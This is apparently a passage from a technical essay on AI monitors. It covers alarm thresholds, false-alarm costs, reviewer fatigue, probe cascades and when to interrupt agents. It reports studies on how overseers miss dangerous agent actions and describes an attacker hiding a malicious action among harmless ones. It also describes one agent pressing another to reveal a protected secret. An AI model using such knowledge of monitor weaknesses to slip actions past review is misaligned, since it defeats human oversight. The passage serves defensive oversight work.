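Logging an alarm can neither spoil the model's work nor prevent an error. The other responses are worth using only if the monitor is precise enough that acting on its alarms does more good than harm.

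### Asking the model to rethink

Besides counting natural recoveries, Theron measured what happens when an alarm casts doubt on sound reasoning. The four models wrote confidence ratings after every step of a maths solution. Theron cut solutions off partway through, set the ratings for the last remaining step to either 95% or 10%, and had the model finish each version eight times. The 10% rating stood in for an alarm. Some of the shortened solutions ended at the model's first error, and others were correct up to the cut. In "passive" mode, the prompt gave no instructions about low ratings. In "active" mode, it told the model to re-examine earlier steps if its rating for the solution so far fell below 50%.

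In passive mode, Llama-3.1-8B completed 81.8% of the sound solutions correctly with the high rating and 68.8% with the low one, a loss of 13 points. In active mode the loss was 22.8 points, and the low rating made the model go back over its work in 92% of continuations. After real errors, the low rating raised the success rate from 10.6% to 20.8% in passive mode and from 16.6% to 32.5% in active mode.

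Let π be the monitor's precision, G the gain in success rate when an alarm points to a real error, and L the loss when it interrupts sound reasoning. Then

average change per alarm = π × G − (1 − π) × L

The change is zero when πG = (1 − π)L, which rearranges to

break-even precision = L / (L + G)

For Llama in passive mode, every 100 right alarms add 10.2 correct answers and every 100 false alarms lose 13.0, so the alarms break even when 13.0 / (13.0 + 10.2), or 56%, of them are right. If 65 of 100 alarms are right, those 65 add about 6.6 correct answers and the other 35 lose about 4.6, a net gain of about 2. If only 25 are right, those 25 add about 2.6 and the other 75 lose about 9.8, a net loss of about 7.

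| Model | Mode | Loss on sound steps (points) | Gain on errors (points) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | passive | 3.5 | 6.3 | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | active | 5.8 | 15.0 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | passive | 13.0 | 10.2 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | active | 22.8 | 15.9 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | passive | 7.6 | 3.7 | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | active | 11.0 | 2.5 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | passive | 18.1 | 22.5 | 44.6% |
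| Phi-4 | active | 9.1 | 35.0 | 20.5% |

In active mode, Qwen would gain even if 70% of the alarms were wrong. Mistral needs a very precise monitor because it can rarely repair an error, even when told to look for one. Phi-4's figures are uncertain because they are based on only 18 sound solutions and its loss in active mode was not statistically significant.

The break-even figures may also be too low for some models. Theron measured the gain against a forced rating of 95%, but an operator without an alarm would leave the model's own rating in place. With its own rating, Llama in passive mode recovered from 13.4% of errors, so the alarm's gain over that baseline was 7.4 points. If the loss stayed the same, the break-even precision would rise to about 64%. Theron didn't run the sound solutions with the models' own ratings, so the exact figure is unknown.

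Because false alarms add up over steps, a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per step has a 23% chance of interrupting at least once in five sound steps. At Llama's passive loss of 13 points per interruption, the resulting loss would be about 3 points. Theron treats it as a further loss of 22.6 points, which would be correct only if every interruption ruined the solution.

### Little to gain from transient errors

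If the model was going to correct an error anyway, asking it to rethink can't improve the final answer. At best the alarm wastes some computation, and at worst the model abandons a correction it would have made. The average change then has three parts:

change = persistent share × G − sound share × L − transient share × L′

L′ is the loss from interrupting a model that would have recovered. None of these experiments measured it separately, though whether a monitor is worth using can depend on it. In the earlier example, the hypothetical monitor raised 714 alarms, of which 180 were on persistent errors, 441 on transient errors and 93 on clean runs. With Llama's passive gain and loss, acting on these alarms would add about 0.9 correct answers per 100 alarms if L′ were zero, but would lose about 7 per 100 if L′ were as large as L.

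Asking a model to revise only its wrong answers may still improve accuracy very little. Yuan and colleagues asked two Qwen models to revise their finished solutions. When the models revised every answer, accuracy fell from 60% to 57% for the smaller model and from 70% to 67% for the larger. When the researchers used the correct answers to request revisions only where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by one percentage point for each model.

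For the smaller model, a one-point gain means revision fixed about 1 in 40 wrong answers. If revising every answer fixed the same number, it must also have spoiled about 4 of every 60 right answers. That gives L = 6.7%, G = 2.5% and a break-even precision of 73%. The differences are small enough to be partly noise. Theron found much larger gains, probably because the doubt came directly after the error and the test used only problems the model sometimes solved. Yuan and colleagues asked for revisions after the model had finished its solution, when it had already built on its mistake.

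### Interrupting an agent

False alarms can do more damage to agents, because changing one action can affect every later step. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's steps. Its AUROC was 0.94, although the test steps came from only 21 tasks. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning.

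On 100 questions that required agents to combine several facts, the best version of this intervention cut the success rate of the agent MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38.5%. Qwen-3-8B fell from 57% to 55%, and GLM-4.7 stayed at 70%. Accurate prediction hardly helped in one comparison with Qwen, where following the critic gave a success rate of 51% and interrupting equally often at random steps gave 49%. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent would otherwise have succeeded straight away. Undoing a single action often made an agent drop a correct answer and start an unnecessary search, which set off more interventions. Even if the system had interrupted only the runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by 4 to 8 percentage points.

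Vasudev and colleagues propose a pilot on about 50 tasks, with and without the intervention. If r is the share of failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures, it helps when

baseline failure rate > d / (r + d)

This is the same break-even formula, applied to all tasks instead of to alarms. In a pilot with simulated household tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, so the threshold was 82%. The agent failed 89% of the time, which is above the threshold, and the intervention helped by up to 2.8 points in the full test.

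Only about five of the pilot's 50 tasks succeeded without intervention, so the estimate of d is very uncertain. Agents also vary from run to run, so an intervention with no effect would still seem to rescue some tasks and spoil others, and on average its threshold would equal the failure rate. A failure rate slightly above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of a benefit.

Blocking a single action can be much less disruptive if the agent receives the reason and can try something else. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks the coding agent's actions. It reads text, not activations, but a wrong block has the same effect on the agent. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower second stage, which reasons about whatever the first one flags, reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of 52 real overreaching actions that got through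 rose from 6.6% to 17%.

According to Anthropic, a false alarm in this system usually leads to one retry, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks a person. At the first stage's false-alarm rate, an agent taking only harmless actions would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions. With both stages, it would take about 5,000. A low false-alarm rate therefore matters even when each false alarm causes only a retry.

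Stopping the run is the most drastic response, but it also saves the most computation. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that stops coding agents whose runs look likely to fail. It saved 34% of the tokens and stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. The share of successes among the finished runs rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but these rates imply that the number of solved tasks fell from about 18 to 16 per 100. The agent still solved about 32% more tasks per token, so the false alarms are worth accepting if the operator can use the saved tokens on other, similar tasks, but not if each task has to be done.

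### How much one reviewer can check

An operator can avoid disrupting the model by sending alarms to a person, but every false alarm then uses up some of that person's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who tires. After ℓ reviews, the chance of recognising a dangerous action is

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer is 100% reliable for the first C reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review until it reaches 20%. Turan combined this model of a reviewer with a language model's risk scores for 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting files. The system sends every action that scores above a chosen threshold to the reviewer and allows the rest.

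| Capacity C | Safest share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The risk scores are real measurements, but Turan assumed that the reviewer gets tired. Without that assumption, the policy with the lowest total penalty sent almost everything to the reviewer, because Turan penalized missing the most dangerous actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm. The result that safety is highest when the reviewer checks only some of the actions therefore comes from the assumed fatigue curve.

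In the model, once the reviewer is past capacity, each extra case lowers reliability by two percentage points on every later case, until reliability reaches its floor. If ten dangerous actions are still to come, one extra case means the reviewer will catch 0.2 fewer of them on average. At 80% reliability, sending an action for review is worthwhile only if the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%.

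An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with C = 25, when the system sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who used 50 harmless actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the system sent 26%, the attack succeeded only once the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

Real queues may be worse than this model suggests. Two-thirds of the test actions needed approval or blocking, so false alarms took up much less of the reviewer's time than they would in ordinary use. The model also leaves out the cry-wolf effect, because its simulated reviewer tires equally from true and false alarms. In another way real queues may be better, since the simulated reviewer never recovers with rest. The number of false alarms also depends on who judges the actions. When Turan had a language model label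 the 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers, the cautious one called 45 safe and the pragmatic one called 87 safe.

There is some direct evidence that people get worse at reviewing as they do more of it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected a coding agent's commands. The company replaced one command in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Testers rejected the dangerous command 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

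The decline fits the direction of Turan's curve, but even fresh reviewers were far from perfect. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic was also arguing for automated approval. It doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who approve everything quickly may be overrepresented among those who saw it late.

Outside the laboratory, fatigue is harder to distinguish from justified trust. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who review code from AI agents came to approve more of it while writing 28% fewer comments. The researchers lean towards habituation as the explanation, arguing that reviewers who had learned to trust the agent would still inspect its code as closely as before. That argument is weak, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent also has good reason to check less.

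The content of a review request probably matters, as well as how often requests arrive. In Anthropic's usage data, people rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to run a command, though this may be because plans contain more to disagree with. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files.

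### False alarms by AI overseers

A language model could check the alarms before they reach a person, but it raises false alarms of its own. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested five models on 19 restaurant requests. Each overseer saw a request with several requirements, the candidate restaurants, customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which it had to accept or reject. Half the recommendations were correct, and half violated one requirement. The researchers also varied how much the assistant wrote about its supposed checks:

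| Assistant's account of its checks | Wrong recommendations accepted | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 39% |
| Short | about 1% | 50% |
| Detailed | 0% | 60% |
| Detailed, with an extra claim of verification | 0% | 60% |

The longer accounts made the overseers stricter but not much better at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones. In signal detection terms, the criterion moved while d′ stayed between 2.3 and 2.7. The effect varied widely by model. Between no account and the longest one, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% for a Qwen model, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% for two Claude Opus models. The Qwen model's stated confidence didn't help filter out its false alarms, because it averaged 94 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one.

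Much of the problem arose because the reviews didn't name the restaurant they described, which the overseers mentioned in about 60% of their explanations for false alarms. Adding the restaurant's name cut the Qwen model's false alarm rate with the longest account from 96% to 65%. With the names added, three of the five models still rejected more correct work as the account grew longer.

Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account is worth using only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the account prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms. If only 5% were wrong, it would prevent 0.7 misses and add about 200 false alarms, so a miss would have to be 285 times as harmful. Both ratios are rough, because the 1.4% miss rate represents only about four judgments. The evidence of each error was also always shown,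 and a detailed account might be more useful where errors are harder to see.

Suppose an overseer with these error rates screened the hypothetical monitor's 714 alarms, of which 180 point to a persistent error and 534 are false. Given no account of the model's checks, it would pass on about 178 of the real errors and 208 of the false alarms, raising precision from 25% to 46%. Given a detailed account, it would raise precision to only 36%. The better of the two Claude models, given no account, would raise it to about 60%. Alarms on transient errors might be harder to screen out than these figures suggest, because the overseer would see a real mistake in the reasoning, as the text-based scorers that Yang and colleagues tested did.

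## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

An operator can reduce false alarms without extra screening by raising the monitor's threshold, but the monitor then misses more errors. In signal detection theory, the best threshold depends on how rare the errors are, how bad each kind of mistake is, and how well the monitor separates errors from everything else. Errors that the model corrects raise the best threshold, and in some cases the monitor isn't worth using at any threshold.

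### The optimal criterion

Suppose a monitor has just scored a request, and p is the chance, given that score, that the request contains the event the monitor looks for. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. Then

expected cost of an alarm = (1 − p) × F

expected cost of silence = p × M

The alarm is worth raising when silence would cost at least as much, which means

p / (1 − p) ≥ F / M

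The left side is the odds of an event. By Bayes' rule, these odds are the odds before anyone saw the score, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely an event is to get this score than a non-event:

p / (1 − p) = (event rate / non-event rate) × likelihood ratio

Combining the two lines gives the rule for the threshold:

raise the alarm when likelihood ratio ≥ (non-event rate / event rate) × (F / M)

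Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* derives the same rule with a separate payoff for each of the four outcomes. In that version, M is the difference in payoff between catching an error and missing it, rather than the whole damage the error does. If reviewers can repair only half of the errors they see, M is about half the damage.

In the picture of two bell curves, the likelihood ratio at a score is the height of the event curve divided by the height of the non-event curve. For curves of equal width, the ratio reaches the required value at

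k = d′/2 + ln(required ratio) / d′

where k is the criterion, in standard deviations above the mean of the non-events.

Take a base rate of 0.5%, a miss that costs as much as 20 false alarms, and a d′ of 2. There are 199 non-events for every event, so the required ratio is 199 / 20, or about 10. The criterion is then k = 1 + ln(9.95) / 2 = 2.15, which gives

detection rate = Φ(2 − 2.15) = 44%

false-alarm rate = Φ(−2.15) = 1.6%

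precision = 12%

So at the best threshold, this monitor misses more than half of the errors, and about seven in eight of its alarms are false. Over 10,000 requests, the total cost of misses and false alarms equals that of 717 false alarms, compared with 1,000 if there were no monitor. A threshold halfway between the two curves would catch 84% of the errors, but it would raise about 1,580 false alarms and bring the total cost to about 1,740, much worse than having no monitor.

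At the best threshold, p equals F / (F + M), here 1/21 or 4.8%. This is the break-even precision from the previous section, applied to the weakest alarm instead of the average one. Even if the average precision is 12%, every alarm added by lowering the threshold would be less than 4.8% likely to be right.

The result changes a lot with the inputs:

| Case | Required ratio | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
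|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10 | 44% | 1.6% | 12% |
| Base rate 0.05% | 100 | 10% | 0.05% | 9% |
| Base rate 5% | 0.95 | 85% | 16.5% | 21% |
| Miss costs 200 false alarms | 1.0 | 84% | 15.9% | 2.6% |
| d′ of 3 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% | 25% |

Making errors ten times as common moves the threshold by almost the same amount as making misses ten times as harmful, because the rule uses only the product of the two. The resulting precision is very different, though. For rare disasters, the correct threshold can produce 38 false alarms for every true one, and reviewers will still think the monitor is bad.

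The inputs can be rough estimates. If the operator in the example believed the base rate was 1% when it was actually 0.5%, the threshold would be about a third of a standard deviation too low, and the total cost would rise by about 9%. Calculating the threshold is still better than setting it by feel. Landy cites evidence that people choose poor criteria when events are far from equally likely, as in baggage screening, where the rarity of bombs favors a strict threshold but the harm from missing one favors a lenient one.

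The rule can also set the threshold so high that the monitor raises almost no alarms. Theron's break-even precision of 56% for Llama-3.1-8B means that interrupting sound reasoning did more harm than interrupting an error did good. With the example's base rate and d′, the required ratio would be about 250, and the monitor would catch only about 4% of the errors.

### Weights and budgets in practice

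Real scores rarely follow bell curves, so operators usually set the threshold by trying many values on labelled data and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does this for a monitor on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In its hypothetical scenario, a company uses the model to draft replies to customers, and 2% of the drafts confuse two people's names. The assumed costs are $50 for each error that reaches a customer and $0.42 for the 30 seconds a senior agent spends on each false alarm.

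The required ratio is then 49 × 0.42 / 50 = 0.41, so an alarm is worthwhile even when the score is somewhat more typical of a correct draft. In the trial, the cheapest threshold caught 99% of the errors with almost no false alarms, which cut the expected cost per 1,000 drafts from $1,000 to about $9. I wouldn't expect savings like that in practice, because the monitor had an easier task in the paper's calibration test than recognising that the model has picked the wrong name. It only had to tell prompts in which a certain name was the right answer from prompts that didn't contain the name.

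Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds of their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. Because these weights apply to rates, they already include the base rate. The weights of 50 and 5 correspond to a required likelihood ratio of 10, as in the example. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, they would imply that a missed attack is as bad as about 1,000 false alarms on ordinary prompts.

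The researchers had earlier given missed attacks a weight of 1. Raising it to 5 reduced misses by the probe design they used in most experiments from 17% to 9% on short attacks and from 39% to 26% on attacks spread over several turns. The false alarm rate on ordinary short prompts rose from 0.2% to 0.7%, which more than triples the number of alarms if nearly all traffic is harmless.

Operators who can't say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm can instead set a budget for false alarms and choose the threshold that catches the most events within it, as Gao describes. But every budget implies a ratio between the two harms. With a base rate of 0.5% and a d′ of 2, a false-alarm budget of 5% is optimal only if a miss is about 55 times as bad as a false alarm, and a budget of 1% only if it is about 14 times as bad. It is worth working out this ratio before adopting a customary budget like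 5%. Gao also points out that a monitor can stay within its budget on average but far exceed it on one kind of task. A separate test is needed to tell whether a threshold will stay within its budget on new data.

### Adding errors that the model corrects

The rule treats all non-events alike, but for a monitor that detects wrong answers, non-events include both runs without any error and runs with a transient error, which the model corrects. Suppose, purely for illustration, that of 10,000 requests, 50 contain persistent errors, 1,500 contain transient errors and 8,450 contain neither. This 15% rate of transient errors is near the top of the range that Theron's counts imply for maths problems.

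| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent errors that raise an alarm | 90% (45) | 70% (35) |
| Transient errors that raise an alarm | 60% (900) | 10% (150) |
| Requests with neither that raise an alarm | 1% (about 85) | 0.2% (about 17) |
| All alarms | about 1,030 | about 202 |
| Precision | 4% | 17% |

Moving from the high threshold to the low one catches 10 more persistent errors and adds about 818 false alarms. The low threshold therefore pays only if

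M / F > 818 / 10, or about 82

If the 1,500 transient errors were ordinary clean requests, the same reduction in the threshold would add only about 80 false alarms and would be worthwhile if a miss cost more than 8. The transient errors raise that break-even cost tenfold.

If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 467 false alarms with the high threshold, 1,000 with no monitor, and 1,085 with the low threshold. The low threshold is therefore worse than no monitor, but an operator who tested it only on persistent errors and clean requests would probably be satisfied, because they would see a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

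The high threshold works well here because the example assumes that transient errors tend to score lower than persistent ones. If both had the same distribution of scores, the likelihood ratio could never exceed 1 / q, where q is the share of non-events that contain a transient error. Here q is 15%, so the ceiling is about 6.6. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, an alarm requires a ratio of about 10, so no score would justify one. Because there are 30 transient errors for every persistent one, an alarm could be justified only if a miss were more than 30 times as bad as a false alarm. Otherwise, the operator would need either a monitor that separates the two kinds of error or more information, such as the model's final answer.

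The costs of the two kinds of false alarm can also differ, much as Kramár and colleagues gave different weights to false alarms on ordinary prompts and on security questions. An alarm on a transient error may cost less than one on a clean request, because a reviewer might quickly see that the model has already fixed its mistake. If it cost half as much, the break-even figure for the low threshold would fall from 82 to about 44. If the alarm interrupted the model and spoiled the correction, it could cost more, and the figure would rise above 82.

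### Fixing the alarm unit first

These calculations mean little until the operator has decided what counts as one case. Gao calculated that if a task gets ten independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, 40% of clean tasks will have at least one false alarm. With 20 checks, the share is 64%. If the checks aren't independent, the share for ten checks can range from 5%, when the false alarms all occur in the same tasks, to 50%, when no task has more than one. Retries also add chances for a false alarm, so one of Gao's tests treats ten attempts at the same task as a single unit.

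To keep false alarms to 5% of tasks with ten independent checks, the operator would have to limit them to about 0.5% per check. With a d′ of 2, the chance of catching an error that shows up in just one check would then fall from 64% to 28%. This loss is easy to overlook if researchers report both the false alarm rate and the detection rate per check.

The unit also changes the other inputs to the rule. If 5% of ten-step tasks contain an error, and each error affects a single step, the base rate is 5% per task but 0.5% per step. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm does. If it triggers a retry, each step with a false alarm adds another retry, but if it stops the whole task, only the first false alarm does harm. An operator who combines a base rate per task with a false-alarm rate per step will set the threshold much too low.

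Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, measured how much the unit matters. In the experiments, one AI agent pressed a target agent for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token, that the target's operator had told it to protect. The target often refused several times before giving in. A linear probe read the target's activations at the last input token of each model call, just before the model produced any output. Raghav set the threshold so that 5% of calls in harmless control episodes would raise an alarm.

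The probe's results on Qwen3-32B look good per call, but it raised a false alarm in most episodes without a leak. It caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and flagged 5.5% of the calls in episodes where the target never leaked. Of all flagged calls, 24% were real leaks. Episodes without a leak had a median of 23 scored calls, and 59% of these episodes had at least one flag. If flags were independent, the figure would have been about 69%, but flags clustered in the same episodes. If every flag had stopped the agent, most of the agents that were going to keep the secret would have been stopped unnecessarily.

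Raghav then raised the threshold until the probe flagged only about one in twenty leak-free episodes. At that threshold, it caught 10 of the 38 leaks in time, so limiting false alarms by episode lost about two-thirds of the detections. This result may be slightly optimistic because Raghav chose the stricter threshold on the test episodes themselves to show the trade-off.

The 24% precision also depends on the experiment's high base rate of leaks, about 2% of the scored calls. If only one call in 1,000 were a leak, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 1.5%.

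### When fatigue changes the costs

So far M and F have been constants, as if the thousandth false alarm cost the same as the first and reviewers acted on every true alarm. But if people respond less when they get more alarms, the threshold affects the miss rate in two ways. A lower threshold makes the monitor miss fewer errors, but it can make the reviewers miss more:

errors acted on = errors × detection rate × response rate

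total cost = M × (errors − errors acted on) + F × false alarms

In the illustrative example, the monitor detects 45 persistent errors at the low threshold and 35 at the high one. Reviewers therefore act on more errors at the low threshold only if the share of true alarms they act on is more than 35/45, or 78%, of the share at the high threshold. Suppose they act on 90% of true alarms at the high threshold, which raises 202 alarms in total, but on 60% at the low threshold, which raises 1,030. They then act on 31.5 errors at the high threshold and 27 at the low one. The low threshold is now worse however harmful a miss is, so the earlier figure of 82 no longer applies.

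Nobody has measured this response curve for AI alarms, and hospital evidence is mixed on how strongly response depends on alarm counts. A drop of that size is plausible, though, because in Anthropic's test the share of dangerous commands that paid reviewers rejected fell by about 70% over a session, compared with a drop of a third in this example. If reviewers instead matched their response rate to the precision of the alarms, as most participants did in the laboratory study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, they would act on about 6 errors at the high threshold and 2 at the low one.

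Limited review time has a similar effect, even if reviewers never tire. A team that can check 200 randomly chosen alarms would find almost all of the 35 errors the monitor detects at the high threshold, but only about 9 of the 45 it detects at the low one.

Fatigue also changes the cost of each false alarm. An extra false alarm costs F for the interruption, plus its effect on the response to every real error:

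effective cost = F + M × detected errors × fall in response rate per extra alarm

In the example, the response rate falls by 30 percentage points over about 828 extra alarms, or 0.036 points per alarm. With 35 detected errors, each extra alarm leaves about 0.013 more of them unanswered on average. If a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms (M = 20), this makes a false alarm only about a quarter worse than the interruption alone. If M is 1,000, a false alarm is almost 14 times as bad as the interruption alone. When misses are very harmful, a very low threshold is usually better, but if reviewers are tired, there is also more reason to avoid false alarms.

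A cost estimate is valid only near the alarm rate where it was measured. An operator who halves the threshold should measure the response rate again, for example by slipping known errors into the queue, before deciding whether the change helped.

### Two thresholds with a check between them

A single threshold forces the operator to treat every case as either fine or alarming. With two thresholds, the system ignores low scores, acts at once on high scores and sends everything in between to a more careful check. If a check costs K and always gives the right answer, it is worth using when it costs less than silence and less than an immediate alarm:

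K < p × M and K < (1 − p) × F

So the lower threshold is p = K / M, and the upper one is p = 1 − K / F. Suppose again that the base rate is 0.5%, d′ is 2, and a miss counts as much as 20 false alarms, and that a check counts as much as a twentieth of a false alarm. Cases then go to the check when the chance of an event is between 0.25% and 95%. With a single threshold, the alarm started at 4.8%.

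This monitor would almost never reach 95%, so nearly every alarm would go to the check. The check would receive about 2,600 of 10,000 requests, including 91% of the errors, and the total cost would fall from 717 to about 219. Even if the check missed 10% of the errors it received and wrongly confirmed 2% of the false alarms, the total would be about 360.

Cunningham and colleagues built their system for Claude in roughly this way. The probe can only pass an exchange to a larger classifier, not block it, so a low probe threshold doesn't lead to many refusals. In an earlier version, the first stage was a small language model. The researchers set its threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own tests, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. In the version with the probe, the final decision uses a weighted average of both scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the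 classifier. They found that the errors of a probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, which is probably why the average worked better than either score alone.

Kramár and colleagues tested a version with both thresholds. The probe classifies cases where its score is very low or very high, and a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classifies the rest. At the setting with the lowest weighted error, the language model handled about 8% of cases according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix. The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars were wide. The researchers report that it could beat the language model at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

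To find the two thresholds, they start with the language model deciding every case. They then let the probe decide cases from both ends of its score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about a case that the language model gets wrong. They warn against choosing randomly between two settings to hit an exact budget, since an attacker could repeat a request until it got the more lenient setting.

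*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) tests probes that flag conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes caught about 43% of these conversations, while a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model caught about 55%. The researchers then sent the cases where the probe was least certain to a language model and averaged the two scores. This did better than either monitor alone at a range of computing budgets. It helped even when the language model was small and performed worse than the probe.

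McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues treat a case as uncertain when its score is close to the median. That makes sense if high-stakes cases make up about half of the data, but it wouldn't work for rare events. If only one request in 200 contains an error, the median request almost certainly has no error, and a band around the median would select the wrong cases for checking. The band should depend on the costs and the base rate, as in the calculation above.

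A second check helps only if it is strong enough and uses information the monitor doesn't have. Raghav tried stopping an agent only when the probe and a text-based detector both flagged the same call. At a setting that stopped at most one in twenty leak-free episodes, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaks, compared with 10 for the probe alone. The text detectors missed most leaks at such strict thresholds, so requiring agreement lost detections. *From Correlation to Cause* describes a simpler case of the same problem, in which a second monitor that failed on 5% of requests limited the pair's detection rate to 94%, although the main monitor caught 99%.

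If a language model checks the monitor's alarms, its own threshold also matters. Chen and colleagues found that some overseers rejected more than half of the correct recommendations they saw. Such an overseer would confirm a large share of the monitor's false alarms.

Hospitals similarly grade alarms by urgency. In the UCSF intensive care units, about 15% of the alarms made a sound, and most of the others appeared only as text. Grading can work because staff do distinguish between grades. In the Swedish emergency departments, they responded much faster to severe alarms. But severe alarms also have to be reliable, and a high grade doesn't guarantee high precision. At UCSF, nearly nine in ten of the alarms for serious heart rhythms were false.

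A nurse can also screen automated alerts before they reach a doctor. This protects the doctor's attention, but the nurse still has to check every false alarm and may tire of them. At 30 seconds per alert, the 1,030 alarms from the low threshold in the illustrative example would take more than eight and a half hours to screen. The lower threshold should therefore depend on how many alerts the screener can handle, as well as on how little effort each check takes. A language model could do this first screening without tiring, and people would see only the alerts it passes on.

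### Checks after the model has finished

The timing of the check matters as much as its quality. When a monitor fires in the middle of a computation, the evidence that would show whether the error will persist usually doesn't exist yet. An immediate check finds the same wrong sum that the monitor detected, so even a perfectly accurate reader would confirm the error and let the alarm through. The reader could at best estimate the chance of a correction, which present probes do poorly for errors that models make on their own.

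Once the model has finished, its answer can be checked. If the error no longer affects the answer, the alarm needs no response. Suppose this check dismisses 90% of the false alarms in the illustrative example and keeps 90% of the true ones. It would pass on about 139 of the 1,030 alarms from the low threshold, and 40 or 41 of those would be persistent errors. That is a precision of 29% and an overall detection rate of 81%, compared with 17% and 70% for the high threshold without a check. The later check therefore gives the operator more detections and fewer alarms, which no single threshold in the example can do.

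These accuracy figures are assumptions and may be hard to achieve, because the check may have to solve the problem itself to know whether a final answer is right. It should also judge the answer separately from the working. In Phan and colleagues' $18 example, the written reasoning kept the wrong sum and the wrong conclusion, so a reader who expected the working to be sound would reject a correct answer. None of the cascades above tested a check on errors that the model later corrected, and the Gemini probes couldn't have, because they read only the user's input.

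Waiting also delays the response to errors that persist. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the mix of errors behind the alarms:

| Alarms in the illustrative example | Persistent errors | Transient errors | Transient errors per persistent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the high threshold | 35 | 150 | 4 |
| Between the two thresholds | 10 | 750 | 75 |

If the later check caught every correction and took no resources, waiting would avoid one false alarm for each transient error and delay the response to each persistent one. Waiting would be worthwhile as long as a delayed response did less harm than the number of false alarms in the last column. If a delayed response did as much harm as 10 false alarms, the operator should act at once on scores above the high threshold and hold the others until the model has finished. Like the earlier rule, this one has two thresholds, but here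 they determine when to check a case as well as whether to check it.

For an agent, the wait has to end before the next action that it can't undo, such as sending a message or deleting a file, because that action makes the error persistent. Raghav suggests checking the agent's drafted reply before the system carries it out. This can show whether the error made it into the action while there is still time to stop the action.

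## Combining scores across layers

When a model corrects an error between layers, it does so before producing the next token, so a monitor that reads several layers has scores from before and after the correction. Whether it raises an alarm depends on how it combines those scores. In published comparisons, a plain average does about as well as learned weights. But those comparisons didn't separate transient from persistent errors, and learned weights could be much better at telling them apart.

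### Six rules and one corrected error

Imagine a model with eight layers and a probe at each layer, all scoring the same token from 0 (no error) to 1 (error). These scores are invented:

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient error | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Persistent error | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
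| Late persistent error | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the last row, the middle layers have the right answer and the final layers lose it, as in the experiments where Halawi and colleagues gave models falsely labelled examples. Six kinds of rule turn each row into a single score:

| Rule | Transient | Persistent | Late persistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen layer: layer 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
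| One chosen layer: layer 8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Highest score at any layer | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Mean of all layers | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Late layers only: mean of layers 5–8 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
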